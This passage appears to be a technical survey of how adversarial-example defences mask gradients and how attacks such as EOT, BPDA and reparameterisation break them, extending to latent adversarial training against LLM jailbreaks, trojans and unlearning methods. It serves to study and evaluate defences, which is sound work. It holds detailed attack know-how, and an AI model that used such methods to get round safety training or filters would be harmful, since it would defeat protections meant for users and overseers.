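*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts two random steps in front of an existing ImageNet classifier. The first resizes a 299×299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square. The second places it at a random position in a black 331×331-pixel square. Together, the steps can produce 12,528 different results for each image. They need no training and reduce accuracy only slightly. Inception-v3, a standard network, still recognised 97.3% of the test images that it had classified correctly without them.

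The randomness makes the gradients stochastic. An attacker can compute the correct gradient for one size and position, but the defence will use another. Xie and colleagues anticipated attackers who knew this, so they tested attacks computed against 21 fixed patterns at once. A strong iterative attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 patterns, but only to 62.9% on freshly drawn ones. FGSM, a one-step attack, produced the lowest accuracy on fresh patterns, 32.8%. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, but the iterative attack had fitted its changes too closely to the 21 patterns.

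An attack on all 12,528 patterns, Xie and colleagues wrote, would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. But an attacker doesn't need to process them all. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over the whole distribution $T$ of transformations, and a small random sample is enough to estimate its gradient:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

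At every step, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, applies each one to the current image, computes the $k$ gradients and moves along their average. Because the transformations change at each step, the attack cannot overfit to a particular sample of them.

Suppose half of the transformations give a pixel a derivative of +3 and the other half give −1. The average is +1, so PGD should increase the pixel's value. But PGD uses only the sign, which is wrong half the time with one sample, so its steps up and down tend to cancel. Averaging ten samples gives the right sign about 95% of the time.

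EOT reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Athalye and colleagues ran each altered image through the defence ten times and counted the attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong every time. They could also make the classifier give any wrong answer they chose.

The same defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, had come second among 107 entries in a public competition in 2017. The combination scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773. Success against many existing attacks therefore gave little indication of how the random steps would fare against an attack designed for them.

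The input transformations of Guo and colleagues required both methods. They proposed five ways to clean an image before classifying it:

- cropping and rescaling it;
- reducing the number of colour levels;
- JPEG compression;
- deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly;
- "quilting", which rebuilds the image from patches of clean images.

The best of these had kept over 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, and BPDA with the identity function against colour reduction and compression. Because the last two methods are both random and non-differentiable, they used EOT and BPDA together against those. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0%.

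Guo and colleagues had stressed that an attacker could not know the random choices. They replied that their defence might work better if the attacker also lacked full information about the quilting process, which would be a weaker claim than white-box security. A fairer objection is that the attacks broke each transformation separately, not in combination. Athalye and colleagues conceded this in a talk, but answered that several weak defences together rarely make a strong one unless there is reason to think they cover each other's weaknesses.

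### An error in the attack on SAP

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off random neurons in a trained network, sparing the most active ones. In each layer, it draws neurons $r$ times, with replacement, in proportion to the size of their activations. A neuron that accounts for a share $p$ of the layer's total activation survives with probability

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^r,$$

and SAP divides the activation of each survivor by $q$ to keep the total roughly constant. When $q$ is close to zero, the division makes gradients explode, so SAP also has a numerical fault. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues fixed the numerical problem, averaged ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy.

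One of SAP's designers later found a flaw in this test. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that SAP averages its output over many passes through the network, but Carlini had left out the averaging when he rebuilt it. This made the network less accurate on normal images. To restore accuracy to about 83%, he had set $r$ to twice the number of neurons in the layer, double the value recommended in the SAP paper. In a layer of 1,000 equally active neurons, this keeps 86% of them instead of 63%, so the attacked version was much less random than the real one.

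Against the correct version of SAP, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong answer for fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps. But when Dhillon and Carlini made adversarial images on the original network without SAP and tested them on the defended one, 70% worked. The original network's gradients were evidently better for attacking SAP than the defended network's own. They therefore used BPDA in a new way, applying SAP on the forward pass but not the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

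The original verdict on SAP was thus right, even though the experiment behind it was wrong. Dhillon and Carlini remarked that the need for an unusual setting should have revealed the mistake. They also warned against treating BPDA as a cure-all, because its gradients are deliberately incorrect and often weaken an attack unless the attacker uses the method carefully.

### PixelDefend and the vanishing gradient

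Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) observed in *PixelDefend* that a generative model, a network that learns what typical images are like, assigns low probability to adversarial images. Their defence "purifies" each image before classifying it. It goes through the colour values in order and replaces each with the most probable value under the model within 16 brightness levels of the original. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to eight levels, this raised the accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 46%.

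A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the purifier's choice of each one depends on the earlier ones. To differentiate through the purifier, an attacker has to unroll it into an extremely deep network. If every stage passed on 90% of the gradient, passing through all 3,072 stages would shrink it by a factor of about $10^{140}$, and a computer using standard 32-bit numbers would round the result to zero. Song and colleagues attacked a differentiable version of this unrolled network. After ten hours of computing time on 100 images, the attack had returned images identical to the originals, and none fooled the defence.

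They were also confident because of an experiment in which they tried to purify ten images with a standard gradient-based optimiser, starting from 100 random points for each. Most runs made the images less probable, which they blamed on the generative model's "rugged gradient landscape". That phrase suggests the gradients were erratic as well as vanishing. They concluded that adversarial examples against the whole system were probably hard to find, but published their code and invited others to try.

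Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA. Because a purified image stays close to the original, they ran the purifier on the forward pass and treated it as the identity function on the backward pass. The attack therefore didn't have to optimise over the rugged landscape, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a network trained with PGD gave no more protection than the training alone. Athalye and colleagues also argued that one defence is no more robust than another just because its adversarial examples take ten seconds to find instead of one.

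### Reparameterisation and Defense-GAN

Another way around a long computation is to search only among inputs that the computation leaves unchanged. This is reparameterisation. If the defence processes an image with $g$ before classifying it, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ such that

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

and then searches over $z$ instead of $x$. Suppose $g$ uses a long loop to move any point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker can write $h(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$, which always lies on the circle. The loop has nothing to do, and the attacker only has to differentiate a sine and a cosine.

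Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, the defence searches for the $z$ whose picture is closest to that image and classifies the picture instead. The search is a long run of gradient descent, repeated from several random starts. Samangouei and colleagues unrolled this search and attacked it with no limit on the size of the change, yet at most 30% of the attacks succeeded. With no limit, an attacker could swap in a picture of another digit, so the low success rate showed that the attack was failing to find changes that would have fooled the classifier.

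Athalye and colleagues searched over $z$ directly:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original image $x$. The second is low when the classifier misclassifies the generated image, and $c$ balances the two. The gradient now passes through the generator only once and neither vanishes nor explodes. The search took 50,000 steps, or less than a minute per image, and found an adversarial image every time. The average change to the image was just under 1.5 times as large as for an undefended classifier.

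These pictures would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, which would find each of them unchanged in the generator's output. They did not defeat the real system because its imperfect search returned slightly different pictures, which the classifier often classified correctly. BPDA worked on the real system only 45% of the time, which leaves the 55% in the table. That 55% comes from flaws in the search, not from the idea behind the defence, and a better search would make the system more vulnerable to the first attack. Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN among the open challenges for other attackers.

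### Why two defences held up

Adversarial training with PGD, the method of Mądry and colleagues, adds no rounding, randomness or loop to the network, so an attacker can differentiate through it and get a correct gradient. Training alone can also cause gradient masking, but Athalye and colleagues found no sign of it here. Their attacks succeeded on many images, as expected if the gradients are informative, but did not push accuracy below the level claimed in the defence paper. Mądry and colleagues had also checked for all the known symptoms of masking before publishing.

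Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, was a weak defence, but its claimed accuracy held up. They first trained one network and attacked it with an iterative method. They then trained a second network on the resulting images, along with new ones from single-step attacks. With perturbations capped at 0.015, they claimed only 16% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. PGD training keeps over 70% under the same cap. The claimed and measured figures are close because Na and colleagues had already tested their defence with a strong iterative attack.

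Neither result proves robustness, since a better attack could lower both figures. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel also gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. In 2018, researchers still found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet.

### How researchers regard these defences now

Researchers now cite the seven broken defences mainly as examples of how an evaluation can go wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches the three kinds of obfuscated gradients as a standard definition. Thermometer encoding also lost its theoretical appeal. According to *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), it is essentially rounding with a more complex code, and rounding in any form is unlikely to protect CIFAR-10 images.

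Some defences broken in that period did not mask gradients. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) examined two defences from a computer vision conference. One was a denoiser, a network that cleans images before classification. Unmodified PGD, applied to the denoiser and classifier together, reduced accuracy to 0%. The defence's gradients were usable, so its apparent robustness must have come from weak testing.

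Adversarial training remains the standard baseline. Later networks, trained with more data and computing power, have far exceeded the 47% of 2018 on the same task. Combining adversarial training with one of the broken defences is not a safe way to improve it. Athalye and colleagues found that some combinations, including the one with thermometer encoding, did worse than adversarial training alone.

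## Adversarial training that learns to defeat its own attack

Adversarial training with PGD withstood attacks in 2018, but with a seven-step inner attack, each weight update takes eight backward passes through the network instead of one. Researchers therefore tried inner attacks that needed less computation, often a single FGSM step. This training left some networks with masked gradients, even though they contained no rounding step, randomness or long loop.

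### Why a weak inner attack invites masking

The min-max objective of adversarial training asks for weights that keep the loss low under the worst change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Training with FGSM replaces this maximum with the loss at one particular point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta, x),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad \delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta, x) = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

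The weights now appear twice. They determine the loss at the attacked image, and they also determine which image the attack produces. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible enough network can therefore reach a minimum in two very different ways. Either the loss is low everywhere in the allowed neighbourhood, or it is low only where FGSM lands:

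$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the attacker may change by up to eight brightness levels. In network A, the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at −8 to 0.3 at the original value and 0.5 at +8. FGSM moves to +8 and finds the true maximum, so the training loss is 0.5. In network B, the loss at +8 is 3, but in a small region around the original value the loss slopes the other way. FGSM therefore moves to −8, where the loss is only 0.1. B has the lower training loss even though its worst-case loss is six times as high as A's.

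Tramèr and colleagues compared this with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. However, the usual weight update treats $\delta$ as a constant, so it does not search directly for weights that mislead the attack. It can still reach such weights, and the training loss then does little to move training away from them.

### A masked network on ImageNet

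Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet with Step-LL. This variant of FGSM takes one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives error rates for perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | Error of the undefended network | Error after one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
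| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL images made on a different network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two attack steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The network looked almost immune to the attack used in its training. Yet adversarial images made on a different network fooled it more often than those made with its own gradients, which should not happen if its gradients are informative. The attack also worked better when its first step away from the original image was random than when that step followed the gradient.

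The gradients' average size had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished, but their direction had become less useful to the attack. The cosine between the one-step and many-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Step-LL images made on the trained network also did little harm to undefended networks, so training had weakened the attack more than it had made the network resistant to it.

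A random first step in the inner attack does not necessarily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network this way on MNIST, and it kept more than 90% accuracy against the randomised one-step attack but only 18% against 20 steps of PGD.

Their remedy was to make some of the adversarial training images on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained weights cannot affect. This ensemble adversarial training cut the error under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to 33.4%. It also reduced the masking, since two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step. But white-box attacks that started with a random step or used several steps succeeded about as often as before, so ensemble training mainly defended against attackers without access to the weights. Xie and colleagues had put their random resizing in front of a network trained this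 way in the 2017 competition.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training became popular again when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can produce real robustness. They started FGSM from a random point $\eta$ in the allowed neighbourhood, took a step of size $\alpha$ and clipped the result to the cap:

$$\delta = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

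With a cap of eight levels, this produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after six minutes of training. On MNIST, the networks were small enough for an exact calculation, which proved that 96.8% of the test images had no adversarial example within a cap of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. A one-step inner attack therefore doesn't always lead to masking.

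With other settings, training went well for many epochs (passes through the data), then accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to zero. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Here PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to the attack used in training.

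Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, PGD had never raised the average loss more than 5% above what FGSM achieved, so the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one. A developer who tracked only accuracy under FGSM would have seen a sudden, large improvement. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool.

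### Step size and perturbation radius

Whether training collapses depends strongly on the inner attack's step size. The accuracies below come from Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with a cap of eight levels. The typical change is the root mean square over pixels, calculated from a formula by Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

| Start of the inner attack | Step size (levels) | Typical change per pixel (levels) | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
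|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 8.0 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8 | 6.5 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10 | 7.1 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16 | 8.0 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Ordinary accuracy is as high in the two collapsed settings as in the others, so it can't be used to detect the collapse. Robustness improves as the step grows to 10 levels and disappears beyond 11, so the best setting is close to the ones that collapse.

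Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of the random start to the greater variety of training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change every pixel by exactly plus or minus the cap, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Clipping removes part of the step, and the typical change per pixel becomes

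$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 10$ this is about 7.1. A linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance, so a shorter FGSM step is more likely to change the loss as the gradient predicts. Plain FGSM with a step of seven levels and no randomness did about as well, at 45.4% compared with 45.6%, with each run stopped before any collapse. At $\alpha = 16$ the formula gives the full eight levels again, which fits the collapse in the last row of the table.

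With a shorter step, training still collapses, but at a larger cap. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a cap of about six levels. The random start with $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ extended this to nine, but at ten levels accuracy under PGD was 0%. Adding a second attack step helps but doesn't reliably prevent collapse. At 16 levels, training with two-step PGD averaged 9.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points because only some runs collapsed. Ten-step PGD training reached 33.2%.

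The CIFAR-10 result reversed on ImageNet with a cap of six levels, where FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs with different random seeds, and they did not explain the discrepancy.

### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the exact maximum if the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed neighbourhood. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

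$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}\big([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values. For an image with two pixels, suppose the gradient is $(3, 4)$ at the image and $(4, 3)$ at a nearby point. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is $(3\cdot4 + 4\cdot3)/25 = 0.96$. FGSM brightens both pixels, and doing so also raises the loss around the nearby point. If the nearby gradient is $(4, -3)$ instead, the cosine is $(12 - 12)/25 = 0$. Brightening the second pixel then lowers the loss there, which cancels three quarters of the increase from brightening the first.

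In the ResNet-18 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. It had been 0.85 before training began, so the random starting weights did not cause the drop. In this run, training caused the disagreement between gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues had expected it to reduce.

The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, each of which responds to one small pattern in the image, so depth was not the cause either. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified pixel noise so strongly that even a tiny random change to the image switched many rectifiers on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

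Near-zero alignment only partly resembles gradient shattering. An attacker makes little lasting progress on shattered gradients, but PGD with steps of two levels reduced these networks to 0% accuracy. The gradients were too erratic for one step of eight levels but still good enough for many shorter steps, so "masking against one-step attacks" is the more accurate description.

GradAlign, the regulariser built on this measure, adds a penalty for disagreement to the FGSM training loss:

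$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\,\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used for a cap of eight levels, a fall in alignment from 0.95 to 0.05 raises the penalty from 0.01 to 0.19, so masking now increases the training loss. Because the cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking them. A penalty on gradient size also prevented the collapse at eight levels, but at 16 its results varied widely between runs.

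GradAlign prevented every collapse in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. Robust accuracy was 47.6% for perturbations of eight levels and 28.9% for 16, where plain FGSM training scored 0%. At 16 levels, some or all runs collapsed when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was small, values from 0.25 to 4 worked well, and larger values gradually reduced robustness. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

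High alignment under PGD could in principle be another form of masking, so the researchers also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. At a radius of eight levels, accuracy fell from 47.6% under PGD to 44.5% under AutoAttack, a drop similar to those seen in other adversarially trained networks. At 16 levels it fell further, from 28.9% to 20.6%. Most of the robustness was real, but PGD overestimated it more at the larger radius.

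### The collapse in slow motion

Most researchers had compared networks only once per epoch, which makes the collapse look instantaneous. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. In finer measurements, this cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, so measuring it often enough gives a short warning.

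A weak iterative attack can miss the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under three PGD steps of two levels each rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD broke the network. Masking therefore depends on the attack, and a check with only a few steps may miss the same weaknesses as the inner attack.

Pan's results also complicate the idea that the objective rewards masking. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end, yet the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Pan concluded that the weights drift towards the collapse because doing so barely changes the training loss, not because it lowers the loss.

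The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Pan trained with softened labels, which keep the loss well above zero even for a perfect network, so a change of a few percent can be a considerable part of the achievable reduction. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the FGSM loss fell at the collapse, while the PGD loss rose about tenfold. Plausibly, noise carries the weights to the edge, and staying beyond it then keeps the training loss lower because the inner attack no longer makes the images any harder. Either way, the training objective does nothing to restore robustness.

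To prevent this collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. The underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without the resets and in none of four with them. With the resets, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, about equal to that of multi-step PGD training with averaged weights, for roughly half the compute. The result is sensitive to the threshold. On one random seed, accuracy was 50.6% with a threshold of eight points but 7.9% with a threshold of ten, because the later reset used an average that already included weights from the collapse.

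Pan acknowledged that four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. In one failed run, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high even though the model had lost its robustness on the test set, so the guard would not have triggered.

Other recent methods change the inner attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses the size of the gradient to adapt the norm that limits the FGSM perturbation. This method avoided the collapse at eight levels in every configuration tested and took only 2% longer than FGSM training. But catastrophic overfitting remains a practical problem. In a 2026 benchmark of fast training methods, whose figures Pan reproduces, the method ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation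 of 25 points between seeds, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not.

### Logit pairing

A stronger inner attack does not rule out masking if another term in the loss encourages it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the network's logits, the scores for each class before it converts them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises the difference between the logits $f$ of an image and those of its attacked version:

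$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i;\theta) - f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta)\big\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ images. The researchers also proposed two variants that take less compute because they have no inner attack. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random images, which usually belong to different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both rely on random noise added to the training images.

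In the main result, adversarial training with pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen wrong class, compared with 3.9% without pairing. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 16 levels and took at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 reduced accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the images to the wrong class the attacker had chosen. In plots, the loss around test images was sometimes bumpier than for an undefended network. PGD needed more steps to succeed, but it did not need a larger perturbation.

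Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased networks. The re-test therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it does not check the original figure. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that ALP used targeted attacks during training. A targeted attack moves the input toward one particular class instead of maximizing the loss, so it only loosely approximates the inner maximum.

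The variants that need less compute did even worse. Kannan and colleagues had not released those networks, so Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). The table shows these networks' accuracy on MNIST under increasingly strong PGD attacks, all capped at 76.5 levels.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 levels | 200 steps of 50 levels | 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 restarts |
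|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP, otherwise trained on clean images | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The loss around an image had many local maxima, and only some starting points led to a high one. The SPSA attack estimates the slope from the network's outputs instead of using backpropagation, but this is of little use when the loss surface itself is bumpy. From a single start, SPSA still left logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy.

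ALP fared better on small images. On MNIST, it gave real robustness even without other adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7% with ALP, compared with 7.3% for the best adversarially trained network without it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adding ALP to PGD training raised accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5%. It is unclear whether these small gains are real or whether the attack missed some adversarial examples even with 100 restarts.

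Logit pairing is a useful example of tuning because it has a loss weight, $\lambda$. Kannan and colleagues varied this weight and measured accuracy on MNIST under the 40-step attack. Training with noise alone gave about 25%, and their final logit squeezing network reached 86.4%. For ALP, any weight between 0.2 and 1 gave similar results on MNIST, while weights above 2 did not help on a dataset of house-number photographs.

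Mosbach and colleagues did not repeat this sweep. They trained the low-compute variants at only one value of $\lambda$ per dataset (0.5 on MNIST), so we don't know how real robustness changes with $\lambda$. At that value, 40-step PGD measured 70.6% robust accuracy for logit squeezing, but the true figure was at most 5%. A developer who used that attack to choose $\lambda$ would have been selecting largely for gradient masking.

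Pan's 2026 method also pairs the logits of clean and attacked images. When Pan replaced the clean image in this pairing with the random starting point of the attack, the penalty rewarded flattening the loss in exactly the direction that the attack follows, and robustness disappeared.

### Latent adversarial training

Language models make the inner attack harder to design, because text consists of discrete tokens that an attacker can't nudge along a gradient. Latent adversarial training avoids this by changing the model's hidden activations. If $f_\theta$ computes the activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ does the rest, the version used in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) is

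$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < \varepsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big),$$

where $y$ is a harmless answer to the prompt $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ a harmful one. The inner attack makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training does the opposite. As in FGSM training, the weights affect both the loss and the attack. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the model safe under every allowed change or by making the inner attack miss the harmful ones. (The same is true of defences whose inner attack changes the weights.)

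Recent inner attacks are short. The sparse autoencoder paper uses 16 PGD steps within a radius of 6, applied at four places in the model, and trains for 500 steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps, a radius of 2 and 60 training steps. The baseline in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also uses eight steps. It starts from a random point and each step is a fifth of the radius, so five steps in a constant direction would cross from the centre to the edge. By contrast, an attack with a small fixed learning rate may stay close to its starting point if the gradients are small.

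Eight or 16 attack steps are safer than one, and brief fine-tuning gives the weights less time to drift than training from scratch. But two-step PGD training of image classifiers collapsed at a large radius, and ALP produced masking even though its inner attack was iterative. Whether a radius is too large depends on the distance over which activation gradients still agree, which may differ greatly between models. The attribution patching experiments described earlier relied on similar gradients, and their results ranged from very accurate to useless. The *Trusted Model Environment* recipe limits the incentive to mask by ignoring any token of the unwanted output whose log-probability is already below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), so weakening the attack further on that token gains nothing.

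The available measurements are mostly of behaviour. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested models of up to seven billion parameters on trojans, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, and on attacks not used in training. *Trusted Model Environment* includes prompts beginning with 24 or 32 demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. An attack through a fixed prompt uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't make it fail. But it covers only a few of the changes that the inner attack is supposed to represent, so a model could pass even if a small change to its activations would still produce the harmful answer.

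A direct test is to rerun the inner attack on the finished model with several hundred steps and many random starts. If the loss rises far above its value after 8 or 16 steps, the training attack was missing harmful changes. Comparing gradient alignment within the same radius before and after training can then help show whether training made the gradients less reliable or the attack was too short from the start.

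## Unlearning and circuit breaking by scrambling activations

Most unlearning methods don't run an attack during training, so training cannot reward a model for misleading one. They can still damage the model's gradients as a side effect. Two methods for language models, representation misdirection (RMU) and circuit breakers, deliberately scramble a model's activations on dangerous material. Both looked strong against gradient attacks until other researchers changed the attacks. Gradient ascent, an older method, works on the model's answers instead of its activations, and its main fault is that it often ruins the model.

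### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent uses the unbounded forget loss $-\ell$ described earlier. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, this loss is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The loss is −0.7 at a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million.

Gradient ascent also doesn't weaken as it proceeds. If $p$ is the probability of an answer, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that answer's logit is $1 - p$. In ordinary training, this factor shrinks towards zero as the model learns the answer, so the updates get smaller. In gradient ascent, it approaches 1 as the answer becomes less likely. Training therefore keeps making full-sized updates against an answer the model no longer gives, and those updates change weights that its other abilities depend on.

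Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named this result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors. Under gradient ascent, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. When the model had to forget only two authors, its forgetting score peaked after six gradient steps and then fell drastically. The score measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw those authors, so a ruined model scores badly. Developers can stop early, but the right moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

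The remedy of Zhang and colleagues, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO keeps only the worse one, the answer to forget. If $r$ is the answer's probability divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\log\big(1 + r^\beta\big)\Big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

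As $r$ falls towards zero, so does the loss, and it cannot fall any further. For each example, the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

At the start, $r$ and $w$ are both 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the answer has become 100 times less likely, $w$ is 0.02 if $\beta$ is 1, but 0.77 if $\beta$ is 0.1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

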